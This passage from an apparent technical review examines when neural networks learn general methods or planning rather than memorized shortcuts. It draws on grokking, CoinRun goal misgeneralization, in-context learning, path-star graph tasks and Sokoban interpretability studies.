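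The theory explains which solution training eventually reaches, but a real run may stop before reaching it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a test of eight weight decay strengths on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds for each strength.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
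| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The paper's theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, other things being equal. Networks with a weight decay of 0.01 might therefore have needed around ten times as long as those with 0.1, and some of the failures at low weight decay may be runs that ended too soon. Comparing only 0.01 with 0.5 would suggest that weight decay promotes the general method, while comparing only 0.5 with 5.0 would suggest the opposite.

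Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. Results on this point conflict. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularization, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked it without weight decay, while their weights were growing. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour the general method, with weight decay adding to this effect.

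Small weights may also matter because they make each training step larger relative to the weights. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 0.1 by 10%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to this relative step size, called the effective learning rate. Shrinking the weights has some of the same effect as raising the learning rate, so part of what looks like a regularization effect could equally come from the optimizer's settings.

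More recent work separates the size of the weights from the solution that training reaches. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) concludes that weight size controls how long grokking takes, but that weights do not have to fall below a particular size first. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), which used a control that matched weight size over 30 runs, identifies a drop in the entropy of a network's internal representations, rather than a change in weight size, as the immediate signal that generalization is coming. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites earlier evidence that regularizers favouring few non-zero weights, or weight matrices of low rank, can also produce delayed generalization. The circuit the network ends up using may therefore depend on what the regularizer penalizes.

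If efficiency works the same way for planning, weight decay should favour a planner over stored responses once there are enough different situations to store. The four corridor examples would provide almost no such pressure, and "always go right" would probably be more efficient than either. In larger tasks, a planner would still have to be more efficient than every short heuristic that fits the data. Ungrokking suggests that a network that had learned to plan in many mazes might return to stored paths if its developers continued training it on only a few. Both predictions are conjectures, because these experiments used arithmetic and similar tasks, and no one has measured how large a network's weights must be to implement a planner.

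## Training experiments on the data distribution

In Varma and colleagues' experiments on addition, networks with the same architecture, optimizer and weight decay could either memorize answers or use a general method, depending on the number of training examples. Researchers can study such effects by changing only the data.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. As in the corridor, the training data don't determine the goal, because "collect the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

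Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of these rules a network learns. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. When they moved the coin to a random place after training, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. The result was consistent across random seeds.

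The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in tests, and higher percentages increased this effect.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the original training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward over 1,000 attempts. Langosco and colleagues' own agents missed the coin less often than their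 invisible-coin baseline, so they may still have had a weak tendency to move toward the coin.

These baselines also show how little the data had to change. If an agent that runs right hits a randomly placed coin about half the time, it loses only about 1% of the available reward when the coin is moved in 2% of levels.

One extra example has a similar effect in the corridor. The plain unit from the first section learned "always go right" from four examples with the lamp in cell 5. Suppose we add a fifth, with the lamp in cell 4, the walker in cell 5 and "left" as the correct move. With enough training, gradient descent now brings the weights close to the proportions *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0, which is the rule "toward the lamp". The new example rules out "always go right", but the five examples leave the other 15 moves open, so 32,768 functions still fit the data and the choice among them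 comes from the learner.

The same division applies to CoinRun. Placing coins randomly in 2% of levels penalizes running right, but a network could still have learned exceptions for those levels alone. Shah and colleagues tested the learner's contribution more clearly by training an agent with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent went on to collect coins anywhere, though "go right until the last fifth, then look for the coin" would also have fitted the training data. This may not reflect a preference for general goals. If the network saw one frame at a time and had no memory, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, it may have had no easy way to tell how far along the level it was.

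### Reaching the end as a goal

An agent that ignores the coin may still be pursuing a goal, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. Training with randomly placed coins makes the learned solution more agentic if the criterion for agency is approaching the coin, but less agentic if the criterion is reaching the end of the level, which the original agent already does.

Langosco and colleagues investigated what the original agent was pursuing. Their network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, both built on the same image-processing layers. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, leaving the area the critic rated highest. The actor and critic had therefore generalized differently from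 the same training data.

Walking through the wall is consistent with wanting to get as far right as possible, but also with a fixed habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. A level where the only route to the end starts by going left would help distinguish these two explanations.

Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments come closer to such a test. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a newly generated maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. Always moving up or right would leave it stuck in dead ends, so this behaviour is better evidence of a goal than running right in CoinRun. The behaviour doesn't show planning, and the researchers say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

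They also applied Orseau and colleagues' agent-device comparison to paths across a grid. It gave a path that went efficiently to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being "agent", and one that mostly wandered at random a probability of 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and their list of possible goals included every accessible square, so the test confirms that pursuing the wrong goal can count as agency but does not classify the trained CoinRun agents.

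Changing the data doesn't always change the goal so easily. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit colour and shape equally well as goals, so the preference for colour is an inductive bias, but it is a bias toward one goal over another rather than toward having a goal.

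Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the training episodes in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step episodes, and agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also met situations without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute goal, in two maze tasks and a game with keys and chests. Agents that did badly at the intended goal tended to do well at the substitute, which suggests they had kept their skills and used them to pursue a different goal.

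All these studies compare goals or habits that produce capable behaviour, rather than comparing learners that plan with learners that don't. Shah and colleagues state that, under their definition, a system can have a goal without representing it internally.

### Stored tasks or a general method

Researchers can identify the competing solutions more exactly in studies of in-context learning, where a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. These examples can also fit more than one rule. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of an expression's two unknown variables before evaluating the expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked for the value of 6.

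Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

*y* = *w* · *x* + noise.

Here *x* is a list of eight numbers, and *w* is a hidden list of eight weights that defines the task. The network sees up to 16 examples of *x* and *y* from one task and predicts each *y* from the earlier examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at the start and reused them throughout training, with new examples each time.

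A network could store the training tasks and work out which one it is facing. The best such method averages the stored lists, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−sum of squared errors on the examples ÷ 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, the network could use ridge regression, a general method that calculates *w* directly from the examples and slightly favours small values.

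Suppose each *x* is a single number and training used only *w* = 1 and *w* = 3. If a new task has *w* = 5, the method that relies on stored tasks never estimates *w* above 3, however many examples it gets. With σ² = 0.25, ridge regression estimates *w* at about 4.7 after four noise-free examples with *x* = 1.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like the method that relies on stored tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, the networks behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training for longer on the same tasks brought the network closer to the stored-task method below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training error there.

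The threshold depended on the learner. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay lowered it but also made the networks less accurate. With a larger network, increasing the length of *w* from 8 to 16 and then to 32 only roughly doubled the threshold each time.

This is not inductive bias in the strict sense, because the two methods do not fit the training data equally well. The learner learned a general method that was less accurate on its training tasks than the other, so whatever favoured the general method had to outweigh the difference in fit.

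### A general method that fades

More training can also reverse the outcome. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images, three of which showed the same character as a final, unlabelled image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image or memorize each character's label.

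To see which it did, the researchers tested it on inputs with the characters randomly relabelled as 0 or 1, where only copying works, and on inputs with no matching image, where only memory works. Copying appeared first and later faded, while memory slowly improved and the training error kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps. The decline became clear only in runs of up to 50 million steps.

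Changes to the data affected how long copying lasted. With 256,000 labelled images, copying was stronger and faded more slowly when the images covered 12,800 characters than when they covered 1,600. Making some characters moderately more common made copying appear and fade later, but a very uneven distribution kept it from appearing. The learner also mattered, since a suitable penalty on large weights seemed to keep copying from fading at all during training.

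Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a two-layer transformer trained on a simpler version of this task. They found that the final solution was a hybrid in which the network had learned each character's label but could give that label only if it appeared in the input. To measure the balance between the two solutions, they swapped the labels of the two images in the input. Early in training the network followed the swapped labels, and later it gave the labels it had learned.

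Both solutions used nearly the same second layer. The switch came from the first layer, which stopped passing information from each image to the label after it. When the researchers trained a network on data where only copying worked, it learned very slowly. But when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid solution, it learned to copy quickly. A solution can therefore appear partly because it shares components with another solution that later replaces it.

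The researchers also changed the data so that the matching image was identical to the one the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. The new data still allowed both solutions but made matching easier.

### Predicting the choice from fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for when a network will memorize and when it will generalize. It gives the natural logarithm of the odds of memorizing:

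log odds = γ × *N*^(1 − α) × Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β).

*N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing method's average error is on the training tasks. *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general methods, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each method needs. α and γ set how quickly evidence from training builds up, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. All three depend on the learner and the type of task.

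At the start of training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler general method. The fit term grows with training and can eventually favour memorizing. They become equal at

*N** = (complexity term ÷ (γ × Δ*L*))^(1 ÷ (1 − α)).

If the complexity term is 30, γ × Δ*L* is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the network switches to memorizing at *N* = 90,000. The log odds of memorizing are −10 at *N* = 40,000, or odds of about 1 to 22,000, and +10 at *N* = 160,000. If more varied data double the complexity term and halve the advantage in fit, the switch moves to *N* = 1,440,000, 16 times as late.

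To predict a network's output, the model averages the outputs of the two methods, weighted by each method's probability. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ on some of the conditions from 11 training runs, then tested the model on other conditions. Besides regression and classification, they used a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The network can do this by working out which training urn the balls come from or by counting the colours so far.

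| Task | Measure | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement with the network | 0.92 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

These averages cover 72 grids of conditions with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes. The results are impressive for a model with three fitted parameters, but the researchers had to supply both candidate methods in advance. They acknowledge that their tasks suit a model with only two candidates and that compressed code is a crude measure of how complex a method is for a transformer.

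The formula also suggests that networks trained above the task-diversity threshold may still switch to memorizing, but too late for the experiment to show it. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found that the threshold stayed in the same place. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks. In their account, the general method lasts indefinitely only if memorizing gains almost nothing.

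The effect of network size is less clear. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the layers that process each position separately lowered β and led to more memorizing. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, copying faded more slowly in networks that used longer lists of numbers to represent each input. These are different kinds of width, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may have reduced competition between the two solutions.

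### From general methods to goals

In the formula, the data determine how much accuracy a general method gains or loses and how much a rival method would have to store. The learner determines how heavily that storage counts and how quickly differences in accuracy outweigh it.

We can describe CoinRun in the same way. When the coin is always at the end, both rules earn the same reward, so the fit term is zero and only the learner's preference matters. Moving the coin in some levels gives coin-seeking an advantage proportional to the share of levels changed. With α = 0.5, halving that share would make the switch to coin-seeking take four times as long. Applying the formula to CoinRun is a conjecture, because Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on prediction tasks rather than reinforcement learning.

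A general method need not be a planner. Ridge regression and label-copying work on new tasks, but neither involves considering actions or pursuing a goal. In the corridor, the comparison and the simulation make the same move everywhere, so they fit the data equally well however long training lasts. The choice between them therefore depends entirely on how strongly the learner's inductive bias penalizes each one.

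Even when the data rule out every short heuristic, training may not find a planner. Singh and colleagues' two-layer network learned to copy much faster when the data also allowed another solution than when only copying worked. If planning behaves similarly, networks may not learn it most easily from the tasks that most require it.

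## Planning that a network can represent but does not learn

A network that never learns to plan may still be able to represent a planner. An architecture's ability to represent a planner gives us almost no evidence about whether training favors planning, because the same architecture can also represent many other solutions. For example, a network large enough to simulate each move in the corridor can also just compare the two positions. We can draw a firm conclusion only when an architecture cannot represent a solution, because training will then never produce it.

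For language models there is a general argument about expressivity. These models write one token at a time, and the chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into such steps:

P(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃, …) = P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

A model that got every next-token probability right could write out any plan, however much foresight it required. Sceptics reply that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that neither side asks whether training produces an accurate next-token predictor. They designed a simple task on which training fails to produce one.

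### One centre, several arms

The path-star task uses a graph in which several separate arms lead out from a centre node. The model receives the edges in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal, node by node.

Suppose the edges are 7–51, 12–44, 30–7, 19–63, 12–30 and 44–19, each with the node nearer the centre first. The centre is 12 and the goal is 51, so the correct path is 12, 30, 7, 51. Only the first step is difficult, because 12 leads to both 30 and 44. One way to choose is to follow every arm to its end and pick the one that reaches the goal, which is planning in the strict sense. Another is to work back from the goal. Node 7 comes before 51, and 30 comes before 7, so the first step is 30. This method doesn't compare alternatives, but it still requires working out the end of the path before writing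 the beginning.

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the correct tokens before it, even if they would have written different ones. To predict the third node in the example, the model is given "12, 30", so it can find the one edge that starts with 30 and copy the other end, 7. This shortcut works for every node after the first step and does not require the goal.

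Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a network learns the shortcut quickly and then learns nothing more from the later nodes, so it has to learn the first step from the error on that step alone. Suppose the network could apply any of |C| operations at each stage of the way back, such as "find this node in the list and read the entry before it" or "read the entry three places before it". If the way back takes *l* stages, there are |C|^*l* combinations. A combination with one wrong stage ends at an arbitrary node, so it does no better than one that is wrong throughout, and the learner gets no sign that it is close. With four operations, there are 1,024 combinations for five stages and about a million for ten. If the learner got feedback on each stage separately, it would need to try at most 40 operations for ten stages. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under a list of assumptions, that learning from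 the first step alone takes exponential time.

### Perfect in training, guessing afterwards

Each experiment used 200,000 training graphs, with node labels drawn at random from 100 numbers. All the training and test graphs in an experiment had the same number of arms and the same arm length. The networks were a small transformer trained from scratch, a larger one pretrained on text, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. All three learned to fit the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with *d* arms, they wrote the correct path about once in *d* attempts, which is the rate for picking an arm at random. Training some of them for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

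To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step and let the networks continue. Almost all of them followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers instead trained networks to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, even those trained from scratch learned the task.

In another experiment, the networks trained without seeing the correct earlier nodes, which made the shortcut impossible. In most cases they then could not fit even the training graphs. On some of the easier graphs, they fit the training graphs and also solved new ones. These networks learned the last nodes of the path first and the earlier ones later, as we would expect if they were working backward from the goal.

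The networks' perfect training accuracy includes the first step, which the shortcut cannot supply, so they must have fitted the first steps of the training graphs in some way that failed on new graphs. A rule that is right one time in five on new graphs would fit 200,000 random ones by luck with a probability of 5 to the power −200,000. To fit them all, a network has to store roughly 464,000 bits about those particular graphs. A program of a few lines that traces edges backward fits them equally well. A learner that selected the shortest program would have found it, so this result is a counterexample to the compression argument's premise that learners tend to select solutions with short descriptions.

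### A proof that a transformer could do it

Success in reverse does not show that a network could solve the original task, because writing backward takes one lookup per token and lets the network use its own output to track where it is. To write forward, the network has to complete the whole chain of lookups before its first step.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that some setting of a transformer's weights solves this task. He did so by writing programs that solve it in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The simplest programs move along the arms one edge at a time and need a number of layers proportional to the arm's length. A more complicated program doubles the distance it covers at each stage, so the number of stages grows roughly with the logarithm of the arm's length.

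One program works for a standard language model, in which each position can read only earlier positions. It needs separate rules depending on whether an edge is listed before or after the edge that leads to it. Frydenlund stresses that such a program does not show that training would find the weights to implement it.

His own training runs did not find them. With two to five arms, none of 11 standard models learned the forward task at any size, and all of them learned the reverse. He then had the models predict only the first step, which removes the shortcut because there are no later nodes to predict. They still failed, so removing the shortcut did not make the first step easier to learn, though the shortcut may take away useful feedback.

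An encoder, a transformer in which every position can read the whole input, did much better. Frydenlund gave it extra layers and paired each graph with more than one goal during training, so that the correct answer for a graph depended on the goal. It learned the task in at least 91% of runs for every number of arms he tried. The standard model still failed with the same changes.

### Easier problems along the way

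A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got standard models to learn the task. He used a small transformer with eight layers and generated new graphs throughout training, up to 100 million of them. This alone was not enough, even for graphs with nine nodes. But several separate changes to the training each made the task learnable:

- hiding some of the revealed nodes, or replacing them with random ones
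- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each step, instead of predicting only the next one
- naming any node on the correct arm as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars.

Frydenlund argues that each change helps by supplying easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is sometimes only two steps from the centre, a single lookup gives the first step. Once the model can do that, a goal three steps away needs only one more lookup. In the example with four operations, the learner can settle each stage in turn instead of searching a million combinations. Several of these changes leave the shortcut fully available, so preventing it is not necessary.

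The effect is easy to miss. When Frydenlund varied the goal's position but went back to training with a fixed set of graphs, 100 possible labels, and the goal listed after the graph, only three of 20 runs succeeded. Other researchers had also tried varying the goal's position and reported that it failed.

Another of his experiments casts doubt on whether the task tests planning. Before writing the path, the model had to list the first node of every arm together with the node at its end. It learned to identify both sets of nodes but usually could not match them, and it solved the task in only four of 80 runs. Matching the nodes requires tracing every arm, so it involves no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is rebuilding the arms from a shuffled list of edges. Standard models could learn the task without other help when he kept each arm's edges in order, even if edges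 from other arms were mixed in.

### The same graphs with another objective

The earlier experiments changed the data or how they were presented to the model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used Bachmann and Nagarajan's 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 labels again, but added a term to the training error. A small extra network, used only during training, takes the transformer's final internal state at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the transformer's state at the next position. It repeats this for several positions, far enough to reach the goal from the centre. Training therefore favours internal states that contain information about the rest of the path.

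With this addition, transformers solved close to 100% of new graphs in all three sizes tested, the largest with seven arms. The architecture was standard, and the correct earlier nodes remained visible during training. The 200,000 graphs therefore contained enough information to learn the task.

An even simpler change also works if there is far more data. Researchers usually compute the error only on the path, because the random graph seems impossible to predict. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) computed it on the list of edges as well. Standard transformers trained this way on up to 50 million graphs, each seen once, got more than 95% of paths exactly right in most settings. They failed when trained on the same number of graphs without the error on the edge list. In some of the larger settings, 50 million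 graphs were not always enough even with the extra error.

Trainin and colleagues leave open why this helps. It may help because the edge list is only partly random. For example, once the edge 30–7 has appeared, node 7 can appear only once more, at the start of another edge, and a model has to keep track of such facts to predict the list well. They also found that accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. They interpret the first jump as learning single edges and the second as learning to combine them.

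The original failure therefore came from the combination of objective and data. Transformers can represent the solution, and standard training can find it if the objective rewards information about the rest of the path or the graph, or if the data include easier cases. Anyone claiming that transformers, or next-token predictors, are biased against looking ahead would have to specify the objective and the data.

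Researchers disagree about how far the failure extends beyond this task. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that models trained on novels might learn to resolve a plot from what came before but not to plan a backstory in advance. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much weaker in natural text, where word meanings provide clues that random labels do not. Teoh and colleagues tested a case in between, the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A standard transformer solved 33.1% of test problems, and one with the extra training term solved up to 58.7%. Most of the models' arithmetic errors came in the last equation, where a model that had chosen poorly earlier would write a false equation ending in the target. This looks like a failure to look ahead, although the game also tests arithmetic.

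### Larger graphs

None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as he added arms or made them longer. Path-star graphs offer few easier cases, which could explain this, but he reports that Saparov and colleagues ran into the same limit with more varied graphs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), they trained standard models on graphs with many shapes and path lengths. The choice of training graphs strongly affected how well the models did on new ones. The models learned to search small graphs, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Letting the models write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, did not solve the problem.

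Frydenlund thinks this is consistent with the path-star results. Graphs of many shapes and lengths include easier cases that identical stars lack, which would explain why the same kind of model succeeded on the varied graphs and failed on the stars. He leaves open why both tasks become harder as the graphs grow. He also warns against using graph search as a stand-in for planning in general, because the difficulty may come from features such as shuffled edges and meaningless labels.

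### A graph stored in the weights

In all these experiments, the model saw a new graph in each input. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead had the network memorize a single huge star. Some examples trained it to name a neighbour of a given node, and these covered every edge in both directions. Others trained it to produce the path from the centre to a given arm's end node. The researchers left a quarter of the arms out of the path examples and tested the network on those arms.

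On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, networks reached up to 100% accuracy on the first step toward an unseen goal, even when that step was the only part of the path they were trained on. Working back from the goal would have taken up to ten lookups, and the training included no easier cases.

The networks appear to choose the first step without the lookups. A network represents each node by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings of nodes on the same arm ended up close together. The network therefore only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most similar to the goal's. Like the comparison in the corridor, this gives the right move without predicting where any move leads. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, which kept those on the same arm from moving closer together, the networks failed.

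This case also shows a preference between two mechanisms that fit the same data. A network can memorize a graph's edges in a lookup table, where the nodes' embeddings are unrelated, or in a geometry that places connected nodes near each other. On small graphs, wide networks needed only two steps of gradient descent to store the edges in a table and about 100 to form the geometry. They still ended up with the geometry, even when trained only on single edges and without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to a known tendency of simpler two-layer networks but say it remains unexplained in deep ones.

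Path-finding can also be learned from observed routes, without a separate list of edges, but success is then harder to interpret. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that in one earlier study the test paths overlapped with the training paths, so the network might have joined pieces of routes it had already seen. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan and tested them on new pairs of starting points and destinations.

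| Measure | Standard training | With the extra training term |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal, on familiar kinds of route | 100% | 100% |
| Valid route between a new pair | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid route when random detours often replace the model's choice | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two different routes to the same place | 65% | 71% |

A perfect map would score 100% on every row. The standard model never predicted an illegal turn in the first test, but in about a third of cases its next moves depended on how it had reached an intersection. Since the training routes were random walks, a model could fit them without searching for a good route, so the results are evidence about its map rather than planning.

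### What would show a preference

These failures and successes show which solutions training can reach. A preference for planning would appear only if training produced a planner when an equally good shortcut was available. In the closest existing case, training produced the shortcut. Trainin and colleagues compared standard transformers with diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples to learn the path-star task, and they nearly always filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. When the models had to give only the first step, they could not use this shortcut, and both kinds needed similar numbers of examples.

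In another test, the graph had a junction near each end of the path, and the input named a node in the middle. The diffusion model started there and worked outward in both directions, so it again avoided choosing between arms. Trainin and colleagues conclude that these models had not really learned to look ahead.

A direct test could add a shortcut to a version of the task that standard transformers can already learn. Every training graph would list the edge from the centre to the correct arm before the centre's other edges, so "take the centre's first listed edge" and "find the arm that ends at the goal" would fit the training data equally well. In the test graphs, the order would be random. The researcher would also train the same learner without the shortcut, to confirm that it can learn to find the arm that ends at the goal.

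Suppose 20 of 100 networks trained with one objective pick the arm that ends at the goal, and five of 100 trained with another objective do. Most networks use the shortcut in both cases, but the first objective has a bias of about 2.2 bits toward looking ahead, relative to the second.

A network that traces the path backward from the goal would still pass this test. To separate tracing from planning, a researcher could add edges that lead from dead ends into the correct arm, so that the way back from the goal also forks. The researcher would then have to look inside the networks that succeed, because they might solve these graphs with a geometry like the one Noroozizadeh and colleagues found. Researchers have found planning inside networks trained to play games. But if a game rewards looking ahead and offers no equally good shortcut, this result shows only that training can produce a planner,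 not that the learning algorithm is biased toward planning.

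## Planning found inside trained game-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled room. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. A short rule such as "push the nearest box to the nearest target" cannot solve many levels, so the game is a common test of planning.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning to find out whether they would learn to plan without a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

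### A recurrent network for Sokoban

The network, a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the room, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbours, using the same small filters everywhere. A DRC(3,3) network runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

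Guez and colleagues compared it with six other architectures on new levels with four boxes.

| Architecture | Structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, memory laid out as a grid | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates sequences of moves | 21% | 84% |
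| LSTM | Recurrent, memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a dynamic programming method | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and VIN were designed around planning algorithms, yet all three solved fewer levels than the plain convolutional network. The table measures success rather than planning, and a network could plan in every run but plan badly. The ranking also depends on the task. When the task was only to find a way around obstacles in a large grid, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps and DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) was slightly ahead.

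Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. To test the effect of extra time, they held the player still at the start of a level while the network kept running. This improved DRC networks' results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help the LSTM. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a later replication, reported a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps.

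A fixed table of moves would not improve with extra time, so the result shows that the network's computation continues over several steps. It doesn't show that the computation is planning, because a network that needed several updates to carry information about a distant wall across its grid would also improve.

### Reading planned moves and changing them

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the computations inside a DRC(3,3) network that solved 97.3% of new levels. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

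They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. Similar probes trained as a control on the picture of the board did far worse. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

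Other probes tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of the actions to take one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. These probes did only slightly better than the control, so the network did not seem to store its plan this way.

In the second step, Bush and colleagues examined how the plans formed. They held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one or assigned a box to a different target. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates plans, but they are qualitative.

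In the third step, they changed the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the player's route in the third layer, the network took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For a box's route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

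Probes and interventions can also succeed on a network that doesn't plan. In the corridor example, the network with a fixed subtraction step computes the lamp's position minus the walker's. If the lamp is in cell 4 and the walker in cell 1, the difference is 3, and a probe could use it to predict three moves to the right. An intervention that made the difference negative would send the walker left. The network would pass both tests although it only compares two positions. Bush and colleagues' control would expose the problem with the probe, because a probe that read the two positions directly would predict the moves just as well. But such a control can't show that a network considered alternatives.

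### Fifty steps ahead

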